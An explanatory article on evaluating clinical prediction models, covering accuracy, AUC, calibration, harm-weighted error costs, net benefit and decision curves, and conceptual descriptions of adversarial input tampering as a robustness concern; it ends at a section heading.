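# Testing clinical prediction models against tampered inputs and weighting their errors by harm

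## Clinical prediction models, their errors, and tampered inputs

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that turns a patient's data into a risk, a diagnosis, a forecast or a recommended dose. Some are equations short enough to work out on a calculator. Others are deep-learning models, which are large neural networks that learn patterns directly from scans or heart traces. Doctors and patients use them to decide who has surgery, who starts a drug and whose scan needs a second look.

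All clinical prediction models make mistakes, and some mistakes do more harm than others. A missed cancer can be fatal, while a false alarm usually leads to another test and some worry. Someone can also cause mistakes on purpose by slightly changing the model's input data. Medical statisticians have mostly studied the harm of errors, and computer security researchers have mostly studied the tampering.

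### From a patient's data to an action

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish diagnostic models, which estimate the probability that a person has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate the probability that the person will develop it. The input can be an image, a few numbers or a stream of readings.

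In a Swedish breast screening trial, commercial software analysed each woman's mammogram and gave it a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

American cardiologists use a set of equations called PREVENT to estimate, from patient records, the chance of cardiovascular disease within ten years. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* lists the inputs as age, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking and current medication, with separate equations for men and women. The 2026 American guideline on blood lipids divides the ten-year risk into low (under 3%), borderline (3% to under 5%), intermediate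 (5% to under 10%) and high (10% or more). Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) explains that doctors consider treatment from 3% because, in trials of statins, benefit exceeded potential harm from about that event rate upwards. Sabouret, Mafrica and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*, warn against using PREVENT as a treatment rule on its own. In the middle of the range, doctors also weigh family history, chronic disease and further tests.

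A glucose forecast works on a much shorter timescale. *Empowering digital health management with on-device large language models for glucose prediction* (Zhu, Howson and Nevado-Holgado, 2026) describes a model that runs on a smartphone. It predicts the next hour of glucose readings from the previous six hours, recorded every five minutes by a sensor under the skin, and from facts such as age and recent insulin doses. If the forecast drops below 70 mg/dL, the model flags a coming episode of hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, which can lead to seizures and loss of consciousness. Devices on the market already use simpler forecasts to warn of low blood sugar. The Dexcom G6 sensor, for example, can sound an alert when glucose is predicted to reach 55 mg/dL or less within 20 minutes.

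In each example, a number leads to an action once it crosses a cutoff. For a predicted risk, the cutoff is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which a patient or clinician would choose to act. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate it with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, often with a threshold of 10%. A surgeon who acts at 10% accepts up to nine unneeded advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from several countries put the reasonable range at 5% to 40%, so the threshold depends on a medical judgement that the data cannot settle.

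### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

A threshold puts every patient into one of four groups. Van Calster and colleagues applied ADNEX with a 10% threshold to 894 women whose tumours doctors later confirmed as malignant or benign.

| Outcome | Meaning for ADNEX | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | Malignant tumour, risk at or above 10% | 414 |
| False negative | Malignant tumour, risk below 10% | 20 |
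| False positive | Benign tumour, risk at or above 10% | 164 |
| True negative | Benign tumour, risk below 10% | 296 |

The usual measures are fractions of these counts:

- Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition: 434 of 894, or 49%.
- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags: 414 of 434, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of people without it whom the model leaves unflagged: 296 of 460, or 64%.
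- Accuracy is the share of all people whom the model classifies correctly: 710 of 894, or 79%.

Accuracy is convenient because it is a single figure, but it gives both kinds of error the same weight. A second model with the error counts swapped, so that it misses 164 cancers and raises 20 false alarms, would also have an accuracy of 79%, but surgeons would not consider the two models equally good.

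Accuracy is also misleading when a disease is rare. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results of the Swedish trial, which enrolled 105,934 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% with the standard reading by two radiologists; specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures describe the whole screening process, including the radiologists' work. In the software group, 1.55 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer, which is a cancer that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These figures imply that just under 1% of the women in that group had cancer and that screening classified about 98.4% of the group correctly. Classifying every woman as healthy would have been correct about 99.2% of the time but would have detected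 no cancers.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, can be calculated without choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect; ADNEX reached 0.91. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though no woman would then reach the 10% threshold. AUC also doesn't account for how harmful each error is. Van Calster and colleagues therefore hold that no AUC, however high, can show that a model is useful.

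The glucose forecast shows how widely these measures can differ. In 46 people with type 1 diabetes whose data had not been used in training, Zhu and colleagues found an accuracy of 95.1% and a specificity of 98.9%, but a sensitivity of 59.6%, so the model missed about two in five low-glucose episodes. They also reported an AUC of 0.79, which is the average of the sensitivity and the specificity. Computing AUC from yes-or-no flags gives this average, so the figure is probably not comparable with the 0.91 for ADNEX, which was computed from graded risks.

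A false negative can occur even when the predicted risk is correct. Of 100 people whose true ten-year risk is 2%, about two will fall ill, and a threshold of 3% will miss them. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. ADNEX was poorly calibrated in these women, who had 23% more cancers than the model had predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the risks, sensitivity rose, but the higher risks also put more benign tumours over the threshold. Accuracy therefore fell, and an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the correction.

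### What counts as tampering

All of these measures assume that the input is a fair record of the patient. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model err. In symbols, it is a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the patient's data written as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a scan; f is the model, including its threshold; and y is the correct answer. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker is assumed able to make. Size can mean the largest change to any one pixel, the number of pixels changed, or an overall distance. The attacker can cause an error by changing the predicted risk only slightly. With a threshold of 10%, lowering it from 12% to 9% for a woman with a malignant tumour makes the model misclassify her.

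*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, calls this an evasion attack and the altered input an adversarial example. Researchers had fooled simple spam filters this way by 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks. They used the model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes with each input) to find the changes that would most worsen its output. An altered picture often looks the same as the original to a person.

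Sensor noise also changes inputs slightly, but nobody chooses its direction, so it can affect a model's output far less than an attack of the same size. For example, a model might multiply each of a million pixels by a weight of size w, positive for some pixels and negative for others, and add up the results. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by ε mostly cancels out, typically shifting the total by ε × w × √1,000,000, or 1,000εw. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move each pixel by the same ε in the harmful direction and shift the total by 1,000,000εw, which is a thousand times as much. Neural networks are more complicated than this sum, but the example shows why a model can pass a test with random noise and still fail against an attacker. Natural robustness, meaning steadiness under accidental variation, is therefore a separate property from adversarial robustness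 and needs its own test.

Other troubles differ from tampering in other ways. With missing data, part of the input is absent. With a shift in the patient population, the inputs may be perfectly accurate, but they come from people or machines unlike those in the training data. Poisoning is deliberate, but the attacker strikes earlier, by inserting or altering examples in the data from which developers build the model. The model can then err on a patient whose own record nobody has touched. (In a backdoor attack the attacker does both, planting a pattern during training and adding it to an input later.)

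*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways researchers use the word "robust" into eight concepts.

| Concept | Where it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | Data collection | Blur or a change of brightness in an image |
| Missing data | Data collection | A variable absent from the record |
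| Label noise | Data collection | Experts who disagree on the diagnosis used for training |
| Imbalanced data | Data collection | Deaths that make up only 11% of COVID-19 cases |
| Feature extraction and selection | Development | Image features that vary with ultrasound contrast |
| Model specification and learning | Development | Results that depend on training settings |
| External data and domain shift | Validation and use | A different CT scanner or age group |
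| Adversarial attacks | Validation and use | Words replaced in clinical notes to change a diagnosis |

Only the last concept involves intent. It covers altered inputs, so poisoned training data falls outside it.

Balendran and colleagues reviewed 274 publications and identified 526 combinations of medical field, data, model and robustness concept. Accidental input alterations were the most common concern, at 27%. Adversarial attacks appeared only in work on deep learning, where they made up 15% of applications, mostly with images. Only one study attacked clinical notes. The count probably understates the research on attacks, because the search ended in March 2023, did not use the word "vulnerability", and left out papers that only proposed a new attack. Still, it suggests that there is far less research on attacks against risk equations such as PREVENT than against models that read scans.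 Even within deep learning, cardiology seems to have a similar gap. *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology* (Ahmad, Ben Ammar and Ibrahim, 2026) reviewed 79 papers and found little emphasis on calibration or on verifying robustness.

Balendran and colleagues also raise the fair objection that adversarial examples usually come from the people who develop or validate models, and do not turn up in real clinical settings. If so, an attack test measures what could happen if someone tampered with the inputs, but does not estimate how often patients will be harmed. How much weight the result deserves depends on who could alter the inputs and what they would gain.

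### Why harm and tampering belong in one evaluation

The standard result of an attack test is robust accuracy, the share of cases that the model still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation found within the budget. Like ordinary accuracy, it counts every error equally. Suppose an attacker can make the model misclassify 40 women it had classified correctly, out of the 894 in the ADNEX study. Accuracy falls from 79% to 75% whichever women they are. If all 40 had malignant tumours, missed cancers rise from 20 to 60. If all 40 had benign tumours, false alarms rise from 164 to 204. A 10% threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, so the first attack adds nine times as much harm as the second.

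An evaluator also cannot assume that errors under attack will occur in the same proportions as ordinary errors. In what Vassilev and colleagues call a targeted attack, the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model should give. ADNEX made about eight false alarms for every missed cancer on untampered data, but an attacker could aim to cause missed cancers, the rarer and worse error.

Harm-weighted scores have the opposite gap. The best known is net benefit, which subtracts harm-weighted false alarms from correct detections. Van Calster and colleagues cover 32 performance measures in five groups, and none of the groups concerns altered inputs. Vassilev and colleagues place ordinary inaccuracy outside their field, but they define robustness in terms of risk, which includes the severity of an attack's outcome.

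A good score on untouched data does not show how well a model withstands tampering. Two models could produce the same four counts in the same 894 women, and so have the same net benefit at the 10% threshold. In one model, most of the women with cancer might have predicted risks that no small change to the input could bring below 10%. In the other, a change too faint to see might bring nearly all of them below it.

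## Measuring how much harm each kind of error does

A wrong prediction harms a patient only if it changes her care. To weigh a missed cancer against a false alarm, an evaluator has to determine what each error leads to and judge how bad that outcome is. The result is a severity weight, which is the number of minor errors that one serious error counts for.

### From a wrong output to a harmed patient

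The chain from an error to its harm has five links: the wrong output, the clinician's response, the test or treatment the patient gets or misses, the medical outcome, and how bad that outcome is. After a false positive in breast screening, for example, the clinic recalls a healthy woman for more scans, and sometimes a surgeon operates. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* estimates that a European woman who attends every two years from age 50 to 69 has about a 20% risk of a false positive and a 3% risk of a biopsy because of one. In British data, 2.3% of women with a false positive had a lumpectomy, an operation to remove part of the breast.

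Most false alarms lead to worry and further tests. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 women who had received this result. Eighteen months after screening, 29% reported anxiety about breast cancer, compared with 13% of women with a normal result. Seven of the 126 called it the worst thing they had experienced, but most remembered it as a minor stress, and 98% said they would attend screening again. A single weight for false alarms has to average over all of these women's experiences.

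In symbols, the expected harm of an error is

(1 − c) × (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …).

Here c is the chance that a clinician corrects the error before it affects care, each p is the chance of a particular outcome if nobody corrects it, and each s is the severity of that outcome.

How often clinicians correct an error can matter as much as how severe it is. Suppose an uncorrected miss does nine times the harm of an uncorrected false alarm. If clinicians catch half of each, the ratio stays at nine. If they catch 80% of the false alarms but only 20% of the misses, the expected harm is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 per miss and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 per false alarm, and the ratio rises to 36. Uneven correction is plausible because an alarm prompts someone to look again and a reassuring result usually does not. In the Swedish screening trial, for example, only the scans with the highest risk score got a second reader. Correction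 rates will differ between clinics, so an evaluator should measure them where the model will be used.

### Valuing outcomes in years of healthy life

The methods for judging severity differ in whom they ask and in what they ask.

| Method | Who usually answers | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Patients or the public | The risk of death they would take for a cure |
| Time trade-off | Patients or the public | The years of life they would give up for full health |
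| Direct question | Clinicians | How many unneeded procedures are worth one case found |
| Discrete choice experiment | Patients, the public or professionals | Which of two tests or treatments they prefer, over a series of pairs |
| Expert panel with a severity scale | Doctors, nurses or pharmacists | How serious each error is |

The standard gamble and the time trade-off both produce a utility, a number for a state of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death. In a standard gamble, a person imagines a lasting illness and a treatment that will either cure her or kill her at once. The interviewer varies the chance of a cure until she finds the gamble and the illness equally good. If that happens at 90%, the utility of the illness is 0.9. In a time trade-off, she compares ten years with the illness to a shorter life in full health. If nine healthy years seem just as good, the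 utility is again 0.9. Multiplying utility by years gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, so ten years at 0.9 count as nine QALYs.

The mammogram false alarms illustrate how to calculate a weight this way. Gram and colleagues found 16 more anxious women per 100 after a false alarm. If anxiety lowers a woman's utility by 0.05 for the whole 18 months, the average loss per false alarm is 0.16 × 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.012 QALYs, or about four days of full health. A missed cancer that shortens a woman's life by two years at a utility of 0.9 means a loss of 1.8 QALYs, as much as 150 false alarms. The utility figures and the two lost years are invented, and halving the assumed effect of anxiety would double the ratio to 300.

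QALYs put death, disability and worry on one scale, but the interviews behind them can understate harm. Someone who hates gambling may refuse even a small risk of death to cure a miserable illness, which makes the illness seem milder than it is. Brief harms can also be missed. Few people would risk death to avoid a week of waiting for a biopsy result, so a standard gamble would give that week a utility of 1, the same as full health.

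### Asking for the exchange rate

A quicker method is to ask a doctor how many unneeded procedures one detected case is worth. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, use prostate biopsy as their example. A urologist who would biopsy at most ten men to find one high-grade cancer accepts nine unneeded biopsies, so delaying that diagnosis counts as nine times as harmful as an unneeded biopsy. The urologist also gives a reasonable range, arguing that nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and that few patients would refuse one at a risk above 20%. Those limits amount to 19 and 4 unneeded biopsies per cancer.

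Such an answer already includes several of the steps between an error and the harm it does. The urologist takes into account that most cancers are still curable after a delay, so an evaluator who multiplied his weight by the chance of death would count that chance twice.

A discrete choice experiment finds the exchange rate from a series of choices. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) describes one in which 75 patients and 50 professionals chose between two versions of CT colonography, a scan that looks for bowel cancer. The standard scan had 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The enhanced scan had 95% sensitivity, enough to find one more cancer per 5,000 people, but its specificity was as low as 10% in some questions. Each false alarm led to an unneeded colonoscopy, with a 1 in 500 chance of a perforated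 bowel. The largest drop in specificity that a participant would accept gave the exchange rate.

The median patient accepted 4,250 extra false alarms for one extra cancer found, and the median professional accepted 1,250. At the stated risk, 4,250 colonoscopies would perforate eight or nine bowels. But 4,250 was the highest number offered, so the experiment could not measure a stronger preference. The researchers showed an extra slide about the harms to participants who accepted even the worst specificity, and 16 of 47 then changed their minds.

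In an online experiment reported in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* (Hall, Spencer and colleagues, 2025), 250 women made 12 choices, each between two imaginary tests and no screening. The tests differed in the number of deaths, false positives, false negatives and overdiagnosed cancers, meaning cancers that would never have caused symptoms. To avoid one death, the women would accept 205 false positives, 2.59 false negatives or 2.35 overdiagnosed cancers. They had read that about 3% of false positives end in needless surgery, so 205 false positives would lead to about six such operations.

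A false negative was as bad as about 79 false positives (205 divided by 2.59), far fewer than Boone and colleagues found. One likely reason is that deaths were a separate feature of each test, so the false negative covered only the remaining harm, such as false reassurance. An evaluator who used 79 as the whole weight of a missed cancer would leave out the deaths. Also, 47% of the women rated the task difficult or very difficult.

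Computer scientists have proposed asking doctors to compare whole models instead. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) introduced this method, called metric elicitation. A doctor sees the counts of correct and wrong results for two models and picks the better one. Each answer rules out some possible weights for the errors, and a program chooses the next pair to narrow the rest. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) pointed out that nobody had reported a test of whether people can make such comparisons. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) describes a trial with ten current or former graduate students, which gives little evidence about how doctors or patients would do.

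### Expert panels and severity scales

Hospitals often grade medication errors on a nine-category scale from the American council NCC MERP (2022). Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error. In B the error never reaches the patient, in C it reaches the patient without causing harm, and in D the patient needs monitoring or treatment to ensure there is no harm. Categories E to H cover temporary harm that needs treatment (E) or a hospital stay (F), permanent harm (G), and a need for life-saving intervention (H). Category I is death. An error of omission, such as failing to give a needed drug, always counts as reaching the patient.

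An error can fall into category B simply because a nurse caught it. To judge a prediction model, a panel should rate what would happen if nobody caught the error, and keep the chance of correction as a separate number. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three senior neonatologists from other hospitals independently graded errors in prescriptions for intravenous feeding, assuming that each had reached the patient. An error stayed in the analysis only if at least two of them chose the same category. In *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews*, pharmacists rated the NCC MERP category and the probability of harm separately, then combined them.

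Graders don't always agree. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) tested the scale on 27 written scenarios. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.61, and it rose to 0.74 after the researchers merged similar categories. When pharmacists and physicians graded 30 errors from real patient charts, kappa was below 0.4.

The categories are also letters, so the scale doesn't measure how much worse F is than E. Even the order is debatable, since needing resuscitation (H) ranks as worse than permanent harm (G), though a resuscitated patient may recover fully. A panel still has to choose the weights, as clinicians did for NOHARM, a test of medical advice from language models. Glucose error grids are also based on clinicians' judgements of danger.

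### Whose values count

Patients and professionals also disagreed about warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes but causes bleeding. Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001), in *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, interviewed 63 physicians who treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, and 61 patients at high risk of developing it. The interviewers explained that without treatment 12 people in 100 would have a stroke within two years and three would have a severe bleed. They then changed one number, alternating between high and low values, until they found each person's limit.

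| What people would accept | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Boone and colleagues: extra false alarms per extra cancer found (median) | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| Devereaux and colleagues: extra bleeds per 100 people if warfarin prevents eight strokes (mean) | 17.4 | 10.3 |
| Devereaux and colleagues: strokes prevented per 100 people to justify two extra bleeds (mean) | 1.8 | 2.5 |

In every row, patients gave more weight than professionals to the more serious outcome. The two warfarin questions should imply the same exchange rate, but patients accepted 17.4 ÷ 8 = 2.2 bleeds per stroke in one and 2 ÷ 1.8 = 1.1 in the other. Part of the gap comes from the design, because interviewers used whole numbers and 74% of patients gave the lowest possible answer of one stroke. Still, an evaluator who had asked only one of the questions would not have known that the exchange rate depended on which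 one was asked.

Taken at face value, the patients' answer about bowel scans implies that they should want to skip the scan and have a colonoscopy straight away. Among 5,000 people, ten have cancer. The standard scan finds 8.5 of them on average and raises about 250 false alarms. Giving everyone a colonoscopy instead would find the other 1.5, if colonoscopy missed nothing, but would add about 4,740 unneeded procedures. That is 3,160 per extra cancer found, fewer than the 4,250 the patients said they would accept. Some patients might agree to skip the scan, but others had probably not realized that their answer implied this.

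Boone and colleagues leave open whether to use the weights of professionals, who know more about complications, or of patients, who live with the results. Vickers and colleagues think that researchers can set a reasonable range without asking patients directly, provided it allows for different preferences. The two comparisons above suggest that a range that doctors choose may leave out the weights many patients want. There are few such comparisons for AI. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies that used choice experiments, and only one included both the public and professionals.

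Patients also disagree with each other. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, surveyed 802 Australians and found that 40% cared most about accuracy, 42% were strongly against AI and 18% were concerned about it. An average across these three groups might describe hardly anyone. The survey can't be used to set severity weights either, because it treated accuracy as one feature and did not separate misses from false alarms.

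Van den Bruel, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *People’s willingness to accept overdetection in cancer screening*, asked 1,000 British adults how many people per 1,000 screened could receive treatment for a harmless cancer before screening became unacceptable. Depending on the scenario, 4% to 7% would accept none, and 7% to 14% would accept all 1,000. The median answers did not rise in proportion to the benefit. Women accepted 150 cases when breast screening prevented one death and 314 when it prevented five, so the number accepted per death prevented fell from 150 to 63. An earlier survey that capped answers at 100 had found a median of one.

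Misunderstanding may explain some of this. In one survey in *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, at least half of the women said they would always attend screening, even if it led to six overdiagnosed cancers for each death avoided, but only 33% could pick out the correct definition of overdetection.

### Other people, money and deaths

Some of the harm falls on people who were not asked about it. A patient thinking about her own scan has no reason to count the person who waits longer because thousands of others need a colonoscopy. False alarms also take up staff time. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* examined a model that warns when hospital patients are getting worse. At a threshold that caught half of the true cases, clinicians had to look at 48 predictions to find one true case. If they start to ignore the alerts,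 they will miss some of the true ones, and a false alarm for one patient then harms another. An evaluator can add these effects to the chain, but needs data on queues and staff behaviour.

Vickers and colleagues note that one doctor may ignore the price of a biopsy while another counts it, so the same answer of "ten biopsies" can mean two things. Boone and colleagues asked what people would pay for the extra sensitivity with no loss of specificity. For cancer, the median patient offered £201 to £500 and the median professional £101 to £200, although the professionals had much higher incomes. Many people declined to answer, and any such figure depends on what people can afford. It is cleaner to weight bodily and mental harm first and report costs alongside it, because if the weight included costs, a cheaper scanner would make a false alarm seem less harmful to the patient.

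All of these methods assume that enough small harms can together be as bad as a death, and some people reject that. In the bowel scan experiment, 30 of the 122 participants analysed would not give up the extra cancer detection to avoid even the largest number of false alarms offered. Some philosophers defend the assumption by pointing out that people drive to the shops, accepting a tiny risk of death for a small convenience. Others reply that letting one person die to spare a million others a headache is different, because none of the million has a complaint nearly as strong as that person's.

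For most medical tests the dispute is narrower, because false alarms sometimes lead to serious injuries, such as perforated bowels, which count even if worry and discomfort are ignored. The problem remains where the smaller harm is only lost sleep or worry. There, an evaluator can limit the number of serious errors instead of weighing them against the smaller harm. *Let Sleeping Patients Lie, avoiding unnecessary overnight vitals monitoring* describes a model that identifies hospital patients whom nurses need not wake for checks. After consulting clinicians, the researchers allowed it to miss at most two patients at risk per 10,000 patient-nights. A limit avoids stating explicitly how many disturbed nights equal one missed patient, though someone still has to justify choosing two rather than one or five.

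### The case for weights and against a single set

Measuring performance without explicit weights still implies a judgement about how much harm each kind of error does. Accuracy weights false positives and false negatives equally, and *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* points out that AUC automatically sets its own weighting. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* stresses that patients' data alone can't supply the right threshold. Explicit weights at least let a patient or doctor see the judgement and object to it.

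The evidence for any single set of weights is weak, though, because answers vary with the person, the wording of the question and the highest number offered. Errors of the same type can also differ in harm. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) argues that misclassifying a clear-cut case is more serious than misclassifying a borderline one, and gives each case its own cost. For patients, this holds only if the clear-cut cases are also the more dangerous ones, and a faint early tumour may be the most important to find.

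The choice of weights matters more for some decisions than for others. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images and can decline when unsure. A language model drafted a sorting of the questions into three levels of harm, which the researchers then reviewed. They compared equal weights with weights of 1, 2 and 4 and weights of 1, 3 and 9. The ranking of the methods for deciding when to answer barely changed. On one dataset, however, the steepest weights roughly halved the share of the weighted workload that a model could handle with an error rate of at most 20%.

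An evaluator choosing between two models may therefore not need an exact weight. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, missed 20 cancers and raised 164 false alarms at its 10% threshold. A hypothetical rival that missed 30 and raised 100 in the same women would trade ten more missed cancers for 64 fewer false alarms, so ADNEX is better for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than 6.4 false alarms. The clinicians' range of thresholds for ADNEX, 5% to 40%, corresponds to weights from 19 down to 1.5, so reasonable clinicians could choose either model. If the rival raised 150 false alarms instead, the break-even weight would be 1.4, and ADNEX would be better across the whole range.

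## Turning harm weights into a decision threshold and a score

Once an evaluator knows how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, they can use simple arithmetic to find the risk at which a doctor should act. They can then use the same weight to score the whole model.

### From two costs to one threshold

Suppose a patient has a probability p of having a disease. Write C(FN) for the harm of missing it and C(FP) for the harm of a false alarm. If the doctor does nothing, the expected harm is p × C(FN), because only a sick patient suffers from the inaction. If the doctor acts, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C(FP). Acting is better when

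p × C(FN) > (1 − p) × C(FP).

The two sides are equal at the threshold probability,

p_t = C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN)).

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the decision threshold p_t is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The threshold is 50% if the two are equally harmful and 1% if a miss is 99 times as harmful.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived this rule for treatment decisions in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues restated it in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) as p_t = 1/(1 + B/H), where B is what a sick patient gains from treatment and H is what a healthy person loses by it. Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a further test in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which produces two thresholds. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, tests first between the two, and treats without testing above the upper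 one.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the rule for a full cost matrix, which also assigns a harm to correct predictions:

p_t = (C(FP) − C(TN)) / (C(FP) − C(TN) + C(FN) − C(TP)).

Correct predictions also need harm weights, because a patient whose cancer the model detects still has cancer and needs surgery. If a missed cancer has a weight of 12, a detected one 3, a false alarm 1 and a correct all-clear 0, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10% again. An evaluator who left out the 3 would get 1/13, or 7.7%, and would treat too many people. Elkan found a similar mistake in the cost matrix for a well-known set of German loan data. In it, refusing a good customer costs the bank 1 and refusing a bad one costs nothing, although the bank has the same cash after either refusal.

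Treatment usually prevents only some of the events that a prognostic model predicts. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and gives 1% of its users an equally serious side effect. Among people with a 10% risk, it prevents one heart attack per 100 and causes one side effect, so the threshold is 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues recommend this calculation, which divides the harm of treatment by the relative reduction in risk, when the event that treatment prevents also defines the disease, as with a recurrent blood clot. In such cases, the classic formula can count the same event twice, once in the probability and once in the harm.

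### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), introduced a score that builds in the threshold:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t/(1 − p_t).

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients. The last fraction is the odds at the threshold. At a 10% threshold it equals 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. Missed cases lower the score because they reduce TP. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven sick patients per 100 with no false positives.

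In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease. A miss has a harm weight of 9 and a false alarm has a weight of 1, so the decision threshold is 10%.

| Strategy | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 180 | 81% | 270 | 0.070 |
| Model B | 30 | 45 | 92.5% | 315 | 0.065 |
| Treat all | 0 | 900 | 10% | 900 | 0 |
| Treat none | 100 | 0 | 90% | 900 | 0 |

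Model B is more accurate, but model A does less harm. Model A is even less accurate than treating nobody, which would miss every case. Total cost and net benefit always rank models the same way in the same patients, because net benefit equals prevalence − total cost / (n × C(FN)). For model A, that is 0.1 − 270/9,000 = 0.07. These figures assume untampered inputs, and an attacker could change the ranking.

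The gap between the models is equivalent to five extra detections per 1,000 patients, or 45 fewer false alarms. With only 100 sick patients, it could easily be due to chance. Even if the two models' errors overlap as much as possible, the difference of 45 in total harm has a standard error of about 42. Vickers and colleagues would still choose A. They compare the choice to deciding between two buses home. A traveller who has to take one of them should take the one with the shorter average journey, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. In their view, uncertainty is mainly a reason to collect more data. The argument works best when both models are equally easy to use. If A needed an invasive test that B did not, they would want a larger margin.

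### Decision curves

People who weigh the harms differently need different thresholds, so a decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside lines for treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero. The net benefit of treating everyone equals the prevalence at a threshold of zero and falls to zero when the threshold equals the prevalence, which is why both baselines score zero in the table. A model is worth using at a given threshold only if its net benefit is higher than that of both baselines.

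Each point on the curve uses the threshold twice, to decide which patients count as positive and to weight the false alarms. The table gives counts for A and B at only one cutoff, so we can't draw their full curves from it. If those classifications stayed the same at every threshold, A would be better for anyone who thinks a miss is worse than 6.75 false alarms, which corresponds to a threshold below about 13%.

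Vickers and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical model for men with a raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. One in ten of these men has high-grade cancer. The model beats both baselines except at thresholds below 2% or 3%. At those thresholds, a man is worried enough about cancer that he should go straight to biopsy. At a 10% threshold, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancers.

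Net benefit is hard to compare between groups of patients because it depends on how many of them have the disease. Model A scored 0.070, while ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, scored 0.44 at its 10% threshold, according to Van Calster and colleagues. Almost half of the women in the ADNEX group had cancer, so a perfect model would have scored 0.49, and advanced surgery for everyone would have scored 0.43. ADNEX's gain over operating on everyone was equivalent to avoiding about 13 unneeded advanced operations per 100 women.

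*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* tells researchers to agree on the range of thresholds with clinicians and patients before the analysis, because otherwise they could pick the range that makes their model look best. If two models' curves cross within the agreed range, neither model is best for everyone. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) proposes a single score across many thresholds for models that inform several decisions at once. But averaging across thresholds requires a weight for each one, so people who disagreed about the threshold may now disagree about the weights.

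### When the predicted risks are wrong

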